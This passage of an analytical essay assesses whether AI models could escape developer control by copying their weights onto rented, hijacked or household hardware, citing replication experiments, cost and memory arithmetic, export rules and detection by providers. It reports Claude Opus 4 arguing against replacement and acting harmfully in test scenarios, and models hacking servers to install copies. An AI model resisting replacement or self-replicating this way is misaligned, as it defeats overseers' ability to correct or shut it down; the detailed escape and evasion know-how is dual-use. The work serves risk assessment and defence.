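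Whether an archive counts as a backup for a model depends on the model's goal, if it has one. If the goal is only for its weights to survive, a company archive is better than a hidden drive, because the company has the key, the hardware and staff who can restore the file. If the goal is to keep running, the archive helps only if the developer decides to run the model again. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader suggested restarting old models from time to time, since this would better satisfy any wish for self-preservation. Another replied that this would have most of the costs of running them full-time. The first reader doubted it, because most of the expense comes from serving millions of users.

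An archive is no use to a model that wants to pursue goals its developer opposes. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially when its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Storing the old weights wouldn't settle an objection to the new model's values. In its retirement interview, by contrast, Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement but hoped its "spark" would endure "in some form" to guide future models. Anthropic warns that the context can bias such answers.

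Anthropic made its promise partly for safety, hoping that models will behave less dangerously if retirement seems less threatening. The announcement reports no test of whether this works. The archive also creates a security burden, because Anthropic must guard a growing collection of old weights for as long as the company exists.

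## Running a copy on rented or hijacked GPUs

The third premise, "Running", is that the hardware able to run a frontier model is scarce and traceable. A stored copy can't produce answers until somebody loads it onto a suitable machine, and anyone who doesn't own one has to rent one or break into one.

### How much memory a running copy needs

At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2's weights would in theory take up 372 GB and fit on five 80 GB GPUs. Real 4-bit files are larger (about 410 GB), and the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so in practice it needs a server with eight GPUs. The 16-bit weights alone need nineteen GPUs, so running that version takes three of these servers.

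The room for text can be considerable. For every token, each layer of the model stores some numbers that it will consult when it processes later tokens, which saves it from recalculating them:

context memory = tokens × layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

If each of GLM-5.2's 78 layers stores 1,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes each (models vary widely on this), every token takes 156 KB, and an agent working with 200,000 tokens of text needs about 31 GB. After loading the 410 GB file of weights, eight 80 GB GPUs have about 230 GB left, enough for one hidden copy of the model to run seven such agents at once.

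Mixture-of-experts models can also run in cheaper memory if the user accepts a lower speed. The software keeps the experts in the server's ordinary memory, which is slower than GPU memory, and reads only those that the model selects for the current token. For a single conversation, the speed limit is roughly:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the weights read for each token

GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, which take up 20 GB at 4 bits each and must be read from memory for every token. Ordinary memory that delivers 400 GB a second therefore allows at most 20 tokens a second. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters would generate about one token a second. Twenty tokens a second is faster than most people read, but at that speed an agent would need about 14 hours to write a million tokens. Long inputs would also be slow to process, because ordinary processors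 do the necessary arithmetic much more slowly than GPUs. A patient user could still run the model this way on a server with one GPU or none, and a search limited to large GPU servers would miss it.

### What the server costs

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for the H100, a widely used 80 GB data-centre GPU. The average for completed rentals, which is weighted towards larger customers, was $2.74 per GPU-hour. The median advertised price was $3.53.

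| GLM-5.2 at | GPUs rented | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 8 | $22–28 | $192,000–247,000 |
| 8 bits | 16 | $44–56 | $384,000–495,000 |
| 16 bits | 24 | $66–85 | $576,000–742,000 |

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents since January have risen 35 percent for H100 GPUs and 160 percent for the newer H200s. Demand is evidently strong, but the hardware isn't scarce enough to prevent someone from running a copy of a model, since anyone with a few hundred dollars can rent an eight-GPU server for a day.

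A copy also doesn't have to run all the time. At these prices, running the 4-bit version for an hour a week would cost $1,100 to $1,500 a year, if the provider had a server free when the user wanted it. Between sessions, the copy would be about as hard to find as any other dormant copy.

Continuous use costs around $20,000 a month, which is affordable for a successful criminal group and trivial for a state. It is an obstacle for a model that has escaped with no money, which would have to earn or steal that amount every month to keep running.

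### Identity checks and what a provider can see

Renting also leaves a trail. The provider has the customer's account name, payment method and network addresses, and it can measure how busy the GPUs are and how much data goes in and out. A stolen card usually works only until its owner or bank notices, so a copy that depends on stolen cards would have to keep moving to new accounts, leaving more for investigators to find.

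Providers generally don't read what is in a customer's memory or on its disks, and customers would object if they did. From outside, a stolen model looks much like any other. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the paper on Palisade's experiment, that large model transfers and servers running models are routine in this industry. Trusted execution environments, which could protect a developer's weights from theft, would also prevent a provider from reading a stolen copy on a rented machine.

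A provider's best chance to stop a covert copy is probably at sign-up, and depends on how carefully it checks the customer's identity. There are many providers to choose from. EconoTimes based its advertised price on 36 listings by 34 of them. Some companies also resell capacity in other companies' data centres, so the owner of the GPUs may never deal with the person who uses them.

The UK's AI Security Institute designed its RepliBench tests to give early warning of autonomous replication, which it thought might be especially difficult to reverse. The models it tested in 2025 could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights out of simply protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks unaided or to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

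Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeded in only 7 percent of independent attempts would meet it. Needing ten attempts may be harmless when a program crashes and the model can try again, but a provider that sees ten failed identity checks may well block the customer.

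RepliBench also tested each skill separately, so it couldn't show whether a model could combine them. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success on self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. AISI had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. The overall figure doesn't show how much models have improved at passing identity checks, the skill that matters most for renting GPUs. A human accomplice or thief with a genuine identity could also pass the checks for the model.

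The US government has proposed making such checks compulsory. In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would require US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency, explained that the requirement would also cover foreign resellers of US providers' services, and that the government could restrict malicious users' access. The rule wouldn't apply to a foreign provider that runs its own GPUs and doesn't resell a US company's service. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as not enacted in March 2025.

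### The US rule on remote access to chips

A narrower rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has been in force since November 19, 2026, and restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent time abroad on the most advanced American chips. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could therefore rent time on them, though the legal position was unsettled.

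Under the BIS rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"). The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, and it applies wherever the data centre is. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the group's 22 members. If a data centre starts serving such a company after it already has the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

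The rule defines a significant amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates the threshold to about 750 H100s.

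An eight-GPU server provides about 1 percent of the rule's threshold. Even a Chinese company could rent enough H100s from one data centre to run 93 copies of GLM-5.2 at 4 bits without reaching it. The rule is aimed at companies that train or run models on a large scale, and a single covert copy falls far below the threshold. The rule also doesn't apply to a criminal group in Europe or a US company, however many GPUs they rent.

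The checks that come with the rule could still help investigators. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects chip suppliers to obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before selling. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, which gives data centres a reason to ask resellers who their customers are.

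An earlier rule, from January 2026, imposes similar checks on advanced chips sold to China and Macau. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the buyer must screen its own customers, including remote ones, for organisations on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries. Neither rule requires anyone to check which model a customer is running. The November rule also removes an export classification for model weights from a 2025 regulation that the government never enforced.

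### Palisade's experiment on hijacked machines

Someone who breaks into a GPU server avoids both the rent and the identity check. In Palisade's May 2026 experiment, Air and colleagues tested whether AI models could break into such a server and set up a working copy of a model on it.

In the main tests, the agent and its target ran in two separate software environments on one GPU server, connected by a private network. The target hosted a website with one planted weakness. The researchers gave the agent the target's location and told it to break in, copy over a model and the software needed to run it, and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

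The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead.

| Model | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
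| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 47 percent, so its tie with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that the two are equally capable. Leaving out refusals is reasonable when measuring what a model can do, especially since the researchers found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and that their refusals depended on the wording of the task. But most of GPT-5.4's runs ended in refusal, which would matter to anyone trying to use it for this task.

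Qwen3.6-27B did all this on a single A100, which the researchers say rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed two H100s.

The step-by-step results are more informative about the third premise than the headline rates. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights in only 8 and got a working copy in 2. Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 runs, copied the weights in 32 and started the software in 26, but only 6 copies worked. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and finished with 29 working copies. Claude could already break into these easy targets reliably in May 2025. Over the next nine months, it learned to install and run a large model on an unfamiliar machine, and that skill should carry over to rented servers, where no break-in is needed.

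The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines from three providers, in Canada, the US, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. It broke into the American machine and set up a copy there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

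This shows that such a chain is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often one would succeed. If each hop had a 33 percent chance of success, three in a row would work about once in 27 tries. In a separate test with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9 percent for the second hop and 6 percent for the third.

Real servers would be harder targets than those in the experiment, which had no web application firewalls or intrusion detection and stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. Every target also had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. Nobody monitored the servers, so the experiment doesn't show how long a copy would last before someone removed it.

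In effect, the researchers measured the chance of success once an agent has found a vulnerable machine that can run the model. Whether copies would multiply also depends on how many such machines each copy finds:

new copies per copy = suitable machines found before removal × chance of success on each

The number of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy would have to find more than three suitable machines in that time. At 81 percent, two would be enough. Speed is unlikely to be the limit, because Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is long enough for more than 250 attempts of 54 minutes each.

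The Palisade researchers think the main bottleneck is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, but they didn't test this. The share of internet-facing servers with suitable GPUs is still small, though growing. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade has also published a simulator of what would happen if agents hacked and spread as effectively in the real world as they did in its tests. The simulator can't show whether they would, because it assumes that agents would do as well against real targets as they did against the planted ones.

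Finding suitable hardware would be much harder for a model the size of GLM-5.2. Each machine in the chain to India had one GPU, but a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2 would have needed an eight-GPU server at every stop, with most of its memory free. Such servers are expensive and usually busy, so somebody would soon ask why a job had failed or slowed down.

### Borrowing a GPU from another hijacked machine

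Ladish conceded that most hacked machines lack suitable GPUs. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this limitation. They built a worm in which infected machines without a suitable GPU send prompts to infected machines that have one and receive text back, so only the machines with suitable GPUs need a copy of the weights.

The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB GPU. At first it ran the model on GPU machines outside the network, which represented earlier victims. As it took over GPU machines inside the network, it installed the model on them and shifted the work there.

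In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm on average gained full control of 23 machines and installed working copies of its program on 20, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of infections had seven generations. Most of these installations did not include a copy of the model, since machines without a GPU got only the worm's program.

An infected machine that only exchanges text with a GPU server needs no 100 GB transfer, which weakens O'Reilly's objection. This arrangement also reduces the number of GPU servers a worm has to find. It suits a frontier model even better than a small one, because one eight-GPU server can run several agents, and each can operate through many ordinary machines.

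But the worm then depends on its few GPU machines. If defenders disabled all of them, the other infected machines would have nothing to do their reasoning. So Guan and colleagues' claim that disabling any subset of infected machines would not neutralise the worm, since the rest would redistribute the work, can't be true of every subset. The traffic would also help defenders find the GPU machines, because a machine that handles requests from dozens of others stands out more than one that works alone.

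The experiment favoured the worm, much as Palisade's did. Every machine had at least one weakness it could exploit, and none had active defences. Guan and colleagues call this density of targets artificial and say they did not test whether the worm could find rare targets or evade monitoring. They also deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so a malicious version might last longer.

They note that the two classes of GPU they used have shipped in the millions over the past four years, which supports Ladish's view that there are plenty of suitable machines for a small model. Neither experiment provides an estimate of how many of these machines are reachable from the internet, badly protected and idle.

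### One copy or a fleet

A single copy of a frontier model on rented hardware could plausibly run unnoticed for months, and perhaps for years, if a person with money and a convincing identity managed it, because that person would be one of thousands of customers doing the same kind of work. The greatest risks would be an investigation of the theft, an accomplice who talked, or conspicuous use of the model, such as attacks that victims traced back to the server. A model acting alone seems more likely to last weeks than years, mainly because it would have to keep finding money, although no experiment has tested this.

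Many copies are harder to keep secret than one. The table below assumes that each copy runs on eight rented H100s and has a 5 percent chance of being discovered each month, independently of the others. The 5 percent is a guess, chosen to show how the risk grows.

| Copies | GPUs | Rent per year | Chance that nobody finds any in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $0.2 million | 95% |
| 10 | 80 | $1.9–2.5 million | 60% |
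| 100 | 800 | $19–25 million | 0.6% |

At that rate, a single copy would have an even chance of lasting a little over 13 months. With a hundred copies, somebody would find about five in the first month. The copies would also share payment sources, software and perhaps a provider, so the first discovery could lead investigators to many of the rest.

Hijacked servers are free but probably don't last as long. If the 10-day median applied to them and the risk of discovery were the same every day, an average server would last about 14 days, and keeping one copy running for a year would take about 25 servers, one after another. A hundred copies would take about 2,500 servers a year, or about seven new eight-GPU servers every day. The median comes only from intrusions that somebody eventually found, so some copies would survive much longer. But a program that fully occupies eight expensive GPUs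 is easier to notice than an intruder who quietly reads files.

If the model fit on one GPU, the same fleet would need one GPU per copy, and far more machines could run it. For a model of GLM-5.2's size, running a handful of copies on rented or hijacked hardware seems realistic. Running a hundred would either cost about $20 million a year in rent or require a supply of vulnerable servers that nobody has shown to exist.

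The number of copies needed depends on what they are for. One server running seven agents could help a criminal group break into companies or let a rival study the model at leisure. A few copies would not be enough for a rogue model to survive a determined search, because the developer, the police and the cloud providers could shut them down one at a time. A hundred would be much harder to eliminate, even after they were noticed, especially if they were spread over many countries and new copies were started faster than defenders could find existing ones.

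## Running one model across many small devices

A hidden copy could run on a few dozen TV boxes or old office computers, each holding a small part of the model. Engineers call this sharding. Data centres do it with the GPUs inside one server, and it also works on cheap devices connected by ordinary networks, though much more slowly.

### How a split model produces a token

A language model runs each token through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of a few thousand numbers, transforms it using its own weights, and passes the new list to the next layer. No layer needs the weights of any other, so different layers can run on different machines. If 15 machines share a model with 30 layers, the first machine runs layers 1 and 2 and sends the result to the second, which runs layers 3 and 4, and so on. The last machine's result determines the next token, which goes back to the first machine.

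The messages are small. A list of 3,000 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up 6 KB, while the gigabytes of weights stay where they are. The cost is in time:

seconds per token = all the machines' working times + all the network delays

A machine's working time is at least the time it takes to read its share of the active weights from memory. Suppose 4 GB of weights must be read for each token. One computer that reads 40 GB a second from memory would take 0.1 seconds per token, so it could generate 10 tokens a second. If ten such computers each held a tenth of the model, each would take 0.01 seconds, but each has to wait for the one before it, so the total would still be 0.1 seconds. If each message between computers takes 20 milliseconds, ten messages add 0.2 seconds per token, and the speed drops to 3.3 tokens a second.

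While one machine works on a conversation, the others can work on different ones, so the line's total output can be much higher than its output for a single conversation. The slowest machine limits that total. In the example, the line could generate up to 100 tokens a second across many conversations, but one machine that took ten times as long as the rest would cut this to 10.

The whole line also stops if any machine in it drops out. If each of 15 machines is available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the line is available only 46 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 15). A running model needs every layer, whereas a coded file in storage can survive the loss of half its pieces. Giving each machine a spare would raise the line's availability to 96 percent but double the number of machines. A spare that takes over also needs the record of the text so far, which it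 must get from a saved copy or recalculate.

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes Petals, a system for pooling computers in different places. Petals assigns layers to machines of unequal power and keeps running when some of them disconnect without warning. It ran Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and BLOOM (176 billion), and was up to ten times faster than offloading, in which a single computer keeps the weights in slower storage and loads them into its GPU piece by piece. Splitting a model can therefore be faster when no available machine can fit all of it in GPU memory.

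A newer program, distributed-llama, splits each layer among the machines so that they all work on the same token at once. In *Qwen3 30B A3B Hits 13 token/s on 4xRaspberry Pi 5*, the program's developer, b4rtazz, reported running a 30-billion-parameter model at 13 tokens per second on four cheap single-board computers. This method needs a fast local network because the machines have to exchange results at every layer. Over the internet, a 48-layer model with one 50-millisecond exchange per layer would spend 2.4 seconds per token waiting.

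### Anthropic's fifteen TV boxes

The most detailed study of how this might help a hidden model comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities in AI models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could spread across household devices and run on them. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, among them. Each box had 4 GB of memory and held two of the model's layers.

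The boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that rate, an agent would need a month to write a million tokens.

Other cheap hardware is much faster. In *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, Findley (2026) ran the same model on a single old storage server that had no GPU and cost less than the boxes combined. The programmer antirez reports that an expensive laptop with 128 GB of memory can run a 2-bit version of DeepSeek v4 Flash, a larger model, at 35 to 40 tokens a second.

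| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 TV boxes, about $825 | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.39 | 34,000 |
| One 2013 server, under $300 | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 5.2 | 450,000 |
| Four Raspberry Pi 5 boards | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13 | 1.1 million |
| One 128 GB laptop | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 35–40 | 3.0–3.5 million |

The TV boxes took about 2.6 seconds per token, or 0.17 seconds per box. Gemma has roughly 4 billion active parameters, so even at 8 bits per parameter, each box had to read only about a quarter of a gigabyte per token. That should take well under a tenth of a second with cheap memory. Slow processors, network delays and unoptimised software probably account for much of the remaining time, and better software might make the boxes several times faster. But a hijacker who found one ordinary computer with enough memory would still do better than with 15 TV boxes.

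A model that fits on one small device avoids the network, but today it can't do much. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a one-billion-parameter model (768 MB at 4 bits) on a home computer with 4 GB of memory. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It kept the rules but then switched on a garage light that wasn't on the list. This was one hobbyist's evening test, and 4 GB has room for a model several times larger.

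A model of frontier size would run very slowly and unreliably on TV boxes. At 4 bits, a single layer of GLM-5.2 takes up about 5 GB, more than one box can hold. With two boxes for each of its 78 layers, the model would need 156 boxes, and each would handle about as many active parameters as in Anthropic's test. If the two boxes in each pair worked in parallel and took 0.17 seconds, each token would take about 13 seconds, and a million tokens would take about five months. Even if each box were available 99 percent of the time, all 156 would be available at once only 21 percent of the time.

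### Models that can spread and models that fit

A self-spreading program would have to do more than run a split model. It would also have to spread through a network and get a model to work on unfamiliar hardware. Zhou and Freeman tested these two parts separately.

In the hardware test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, set up inference on eight of nine types of machine. The machines included Macs, a gaming PC, servers and specialised AI chips, most of them far more powerful than a TV box. The author of conventional malware has to prepare for each kind of device in advance, so this adaptability is the main new thing a model would add.

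Later copies of the model also benefited from earlier ones. According to Infobae, each copy left notes for its successor, and the success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones. Letting the small model get advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, didn't help, apparently because the small model couldn't produce useful questions.

For the network test, the researchers set up eight simulated Android devices in an isolated network, each with an open debugging port that required no password. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

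However, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, on each simulated device, not a copy of itself. The devices couldn't hold GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server. The Llama copies didn't direct the next infections, so switching off that server would have stopped the spread. This makes the trial closer to the worm that Guan and colleagues built, in which GPU machines ran the model for the rest, than to a model running entirely on household devices.

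Real devices would also be harder to break into, though many cheap ones are poorly protected. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that the open port makes their result an upper bound on real-world success.

Zhou and Freeman's main finding is that models able to complete the whole process don't yet fit in these devices' memory. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to carry them out in sequence.

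The largest model that can run depends heavily on the device. Even Qwen3.5-9B takes up 4.5 GB at 4 bits, so it would need two of the TV boxes or heavier compression. On better hardware, models that fit may already be able to copy themselves in easy conditions. Qwen3.6-27B set up working copies of itself in a third of Palisade Research's attempts, though each copy had a data-centre GPU.

### What two million devices would add up to

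Cheap household devices are individually weak, but large numbers of them are vulnerable to hijacking. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control), infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. It used ordinary malware and no AI model. Nobody has shown that eight-GPU servers are vulnerable in large numbers.

Zhou and Freeman estimated how much AI a botnet of that size could run:

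1. Two million boxes in groups of 15 make about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B.
2. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies generate about 52,000 tokens a second in total.
3. That is roughly what 40 H100s could do, which implies about 1,300 tokens a second per H100.

Forty H100s fill five ordinary GPU servers. At October's rental prices, they would cost about $110 to $141 an hour. They could run five copies of GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, which is far more capable than any model the botnet could hold. Someone who mainly wants computing power and can pay for it would do better to rent these servers than to use a botnet of two million TV boxes.

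The estimate also rests on favorable assumptions. According to Tom's Hardware, 4 GB of memory is a relative luxury in such boxes, and the speed figure comes from a local network. The boxes are so slow, however, that an extra 50 milliseconds per message would reduce the speed by only about a quarter. Unreliable boxes would reduce the total more. If 5 percent were offline at any moment and there were no spares, fewer than half the groups would be complete, and the total would fall to the equivalent of about 18 H100s.

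Spreading would also be slow. Anthropic estimates that at the TV boxes' speed, setting up inference on a new host would take Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours and Gemma4-26B-A4B 71 to 150 hours. Gemma's setup would take about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. The researchers calculated these times from their setup tests and the boxes' speed, and didn't time a complete setup on the boxes. Conventional malware can start working on a new device within seconds.

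Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 "agent-years" at 28 hours each. That figure adds up the work of every copy, but the copies would work at the same time, and each new one could help make more. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If the number of Gemma copies doubled every 71 to 150 hours, this would take 7 to 15 weeks. If each of a copy's 15 boxes needed its own 71 to 150 hours of setup, it would take two to more than four years. Both estimates assume that every attempt succeeds, there are always more vulnerable devices within reach, and nobody removes any copies.

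Malware could run much faster if it used conventional code for routine steps and consulted a model only when something unexpected happened, a design Tom's Hardware describes. The model's slowness would then matter only on unfamiliar devices.

### The projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if these models keep improving at their historical rate, and they think small self-replicating models may be possible soon after. They based this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number.

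The index measures general ability, which the researchers acknowledge is only a rough guide to the ability to replicate. A small model could match GLM-5.2's overall score through better mathematics or general knowledge and still lose track during a long installation, much as heavily quantized models do on long tasks. But a developer could train a small model specifically for such work, and the notes that Qwen's copies passed on suggest that experience can partly make up for limited ability.

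Progress could also be faster than the historical rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved on the same index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. But Anthropic's frontier models are much larger than 30 billion parameters, and faster progress at the frontier may not carry over immediately to models that fit on cheap hardware.

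Even if the projection is right, TV boxes may not be able to spread AI by themselves in January 2027. GLM-5.2 succeeded in an easy test, with unprotected ports and a fast server to run on. A 30-billion-parameter model of equal ability would still have to cope with real defences and run across a dozen or more boxes at less than one token a second. The best check would be to repeat the eight-device trial with the strongest small models available at the end of the year, running them on the devices they infect.

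Infobae adds that Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in presenting open weights as the risk, but accepts that this doesn't make the experiment false. The study's published limits support a fairly modest reading anyway. The year-end date seems plausible for a small model that can complete a simplified test, but too early for one that could sustain itself on household devices.

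### Traffic, quarantine and the missing off switch

Zhou and Freeman's strongest reason for concern is that nobody could shut down such a network from one place. In a passage quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they imagine a slow "digital slime mold" running on badly protected devices. They are unsure whether replication would take this form, and say a model could instead break into data centres quickly or cheat people out of computing credits. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes another possibility from the study, in which an agent has no weights of its own and uses stolen credentials to run on a commercial AI service. The size of the weights wouldn't hinder that agent, but the service could cut it off.

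The volume of a split model's traffic might not stand out much, though Tom's Hardware expects the traffic to be very easy to detect. At 8 bits, each TV box's share of Gemma is about 1.7 GB, roughly the size of a film, and TV boxes stream films every day. Once the model is running, a box that sends 6 KB for each of 34,000 tokens a day sends about 200 MB, plus more for the text the model reads.

The pattern of network traffic is more suspicious than the amount. A TV box normally receives video from a few large services and has no reason to exchange small messages with devices in other homes around the clock. TechRadar reports that the researchers list such connections and the delivery of multi-gigabyte files to newly infected devices as signs to look for. A model that spread faster would produce more of both. If the devices downloaded their weights from a public site, the site's operator might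 also notice an unusual number of requests from household connections.

Internet providers are in the best position to act on these signs, because they can see the traffic and know which customer it belongs to. A provider can quarantine an infected customer by limiting their connection to approved sites and redirecting their browser to cleaning instructions. Zhou and Freeman cite experience with Mirai, a botnet of devices such as routers and security cameras. Quarantine cleaned 92 percent of infections within 14 days, compared with 74 percent when customers were not notified.

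At these rates, a model split among many homes without spare devices would probably break within a day. If removals were spread evenly over the two weeks, a single device would have an 84 percent chance of staying infected for a day, but a group of 15 without spares would have a 7 percent chance of staying complete. At the slower rate, without notification, the group's chance would be 24 percent. A copy of Gemma that needed at least 71 hours to set up the next copy would nearly always break before finishing, unless it had many spare devices.

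A model that fit on one device would be much harder to eradicate. Under quarantine, half the infected devices would be clean after about four days. A model with Qwen3.5-9B's setup time of 28 to 51 hours could spread faster than quarantine removed it, if its attempts kept succeeding and it kept finding new targets. So the lack of a way to shut a model down is most worrying for the smallest models, which are also the least capable.

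The Mirai figures may be too optimistic for this purpose. Mirai was stored only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it until the next infection. A program that stored itself permanently would be harder to remove, and the owner of an off-brand TV box may have no easy way to reinstall its software.

Manufacturers can reduce the number of devices that a model could infect. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes the researchers' example of the UK, where devices with default passwords no longer comply with the rules. The researchers also recommend automatic updates and longer support. These measures would also work against ordinary botnets, so they are worth having however quickly small models improve. They do much less for devices already in people's homes, many of which will never receive another update. Zhou and Freeman advise making it harder for self-replicating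 models to spread, but also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay".

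## Whether a smaller or different model can stand in for the original

A hidden copy may not need to be nearly as large as GLM-5.2. The argument from size assumes that nothing smaller would do (the fourth premise, "Substitution"), and whether that is true depends on what the copy is for. Someone might want to preserve the model's exact weights, or only its abilities, whichever weights provide them. Or they might want to preserve its goals and character, as a devoted user would, or as the model itself might if it objected to being replaced.

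There are four main candidates for a substitute:

| Substitute | Exact model | Abilities | Goals and character | What has to be moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Nearly, if compressed lightly | Mostly, down to 2–3 bits | Probably, but little tested | Hundreds of gigabytes |
| Student trained on the original's answers | No | Partly | Uncertain | Text |
| Unrelated open-weight model with the original's instructions | No | Only its own | As far as instructions can carry them | A page or more of text |
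| Agent made of text files that calls the original through its provider | Yes, until the provider cuts it off | All, until then | All, until then | About 50 KB |

Only lossless compression preserves every weight exactly, but it seems reasonable to count a copy quantized to 5 to 6 bits per weight as the same model if it nearly always predicts the same next token as the original, as some do. Companies also serve quantized versions under the original's name. A copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained on public text is harder to classify, because it relearned part of its behaviour from that text.

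Users can't always tell which model they are talking to. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as coming from its own Kimi models.

### How distillation works

Compression keeps the original weights but stores them less precisely. Distillation trains a second model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the first (the teacher). The student has its own weights and can be any size. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

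The student can learn from text that the teacher has written or, if the trainer has full access to the teacher, from the probability it gives every possible next token. If *T*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x* and *S*(*x*) is the student's, there are two common measures of how far apart they are, each summed over all possible tokens:

forward KL = sum of *T*(*x*) × log(*T*(*x*) ÷ *S*(*x*))

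reverse KL = sum of *S*(*x*) × log(*S*(*x*) ÷ *T*(*x*))

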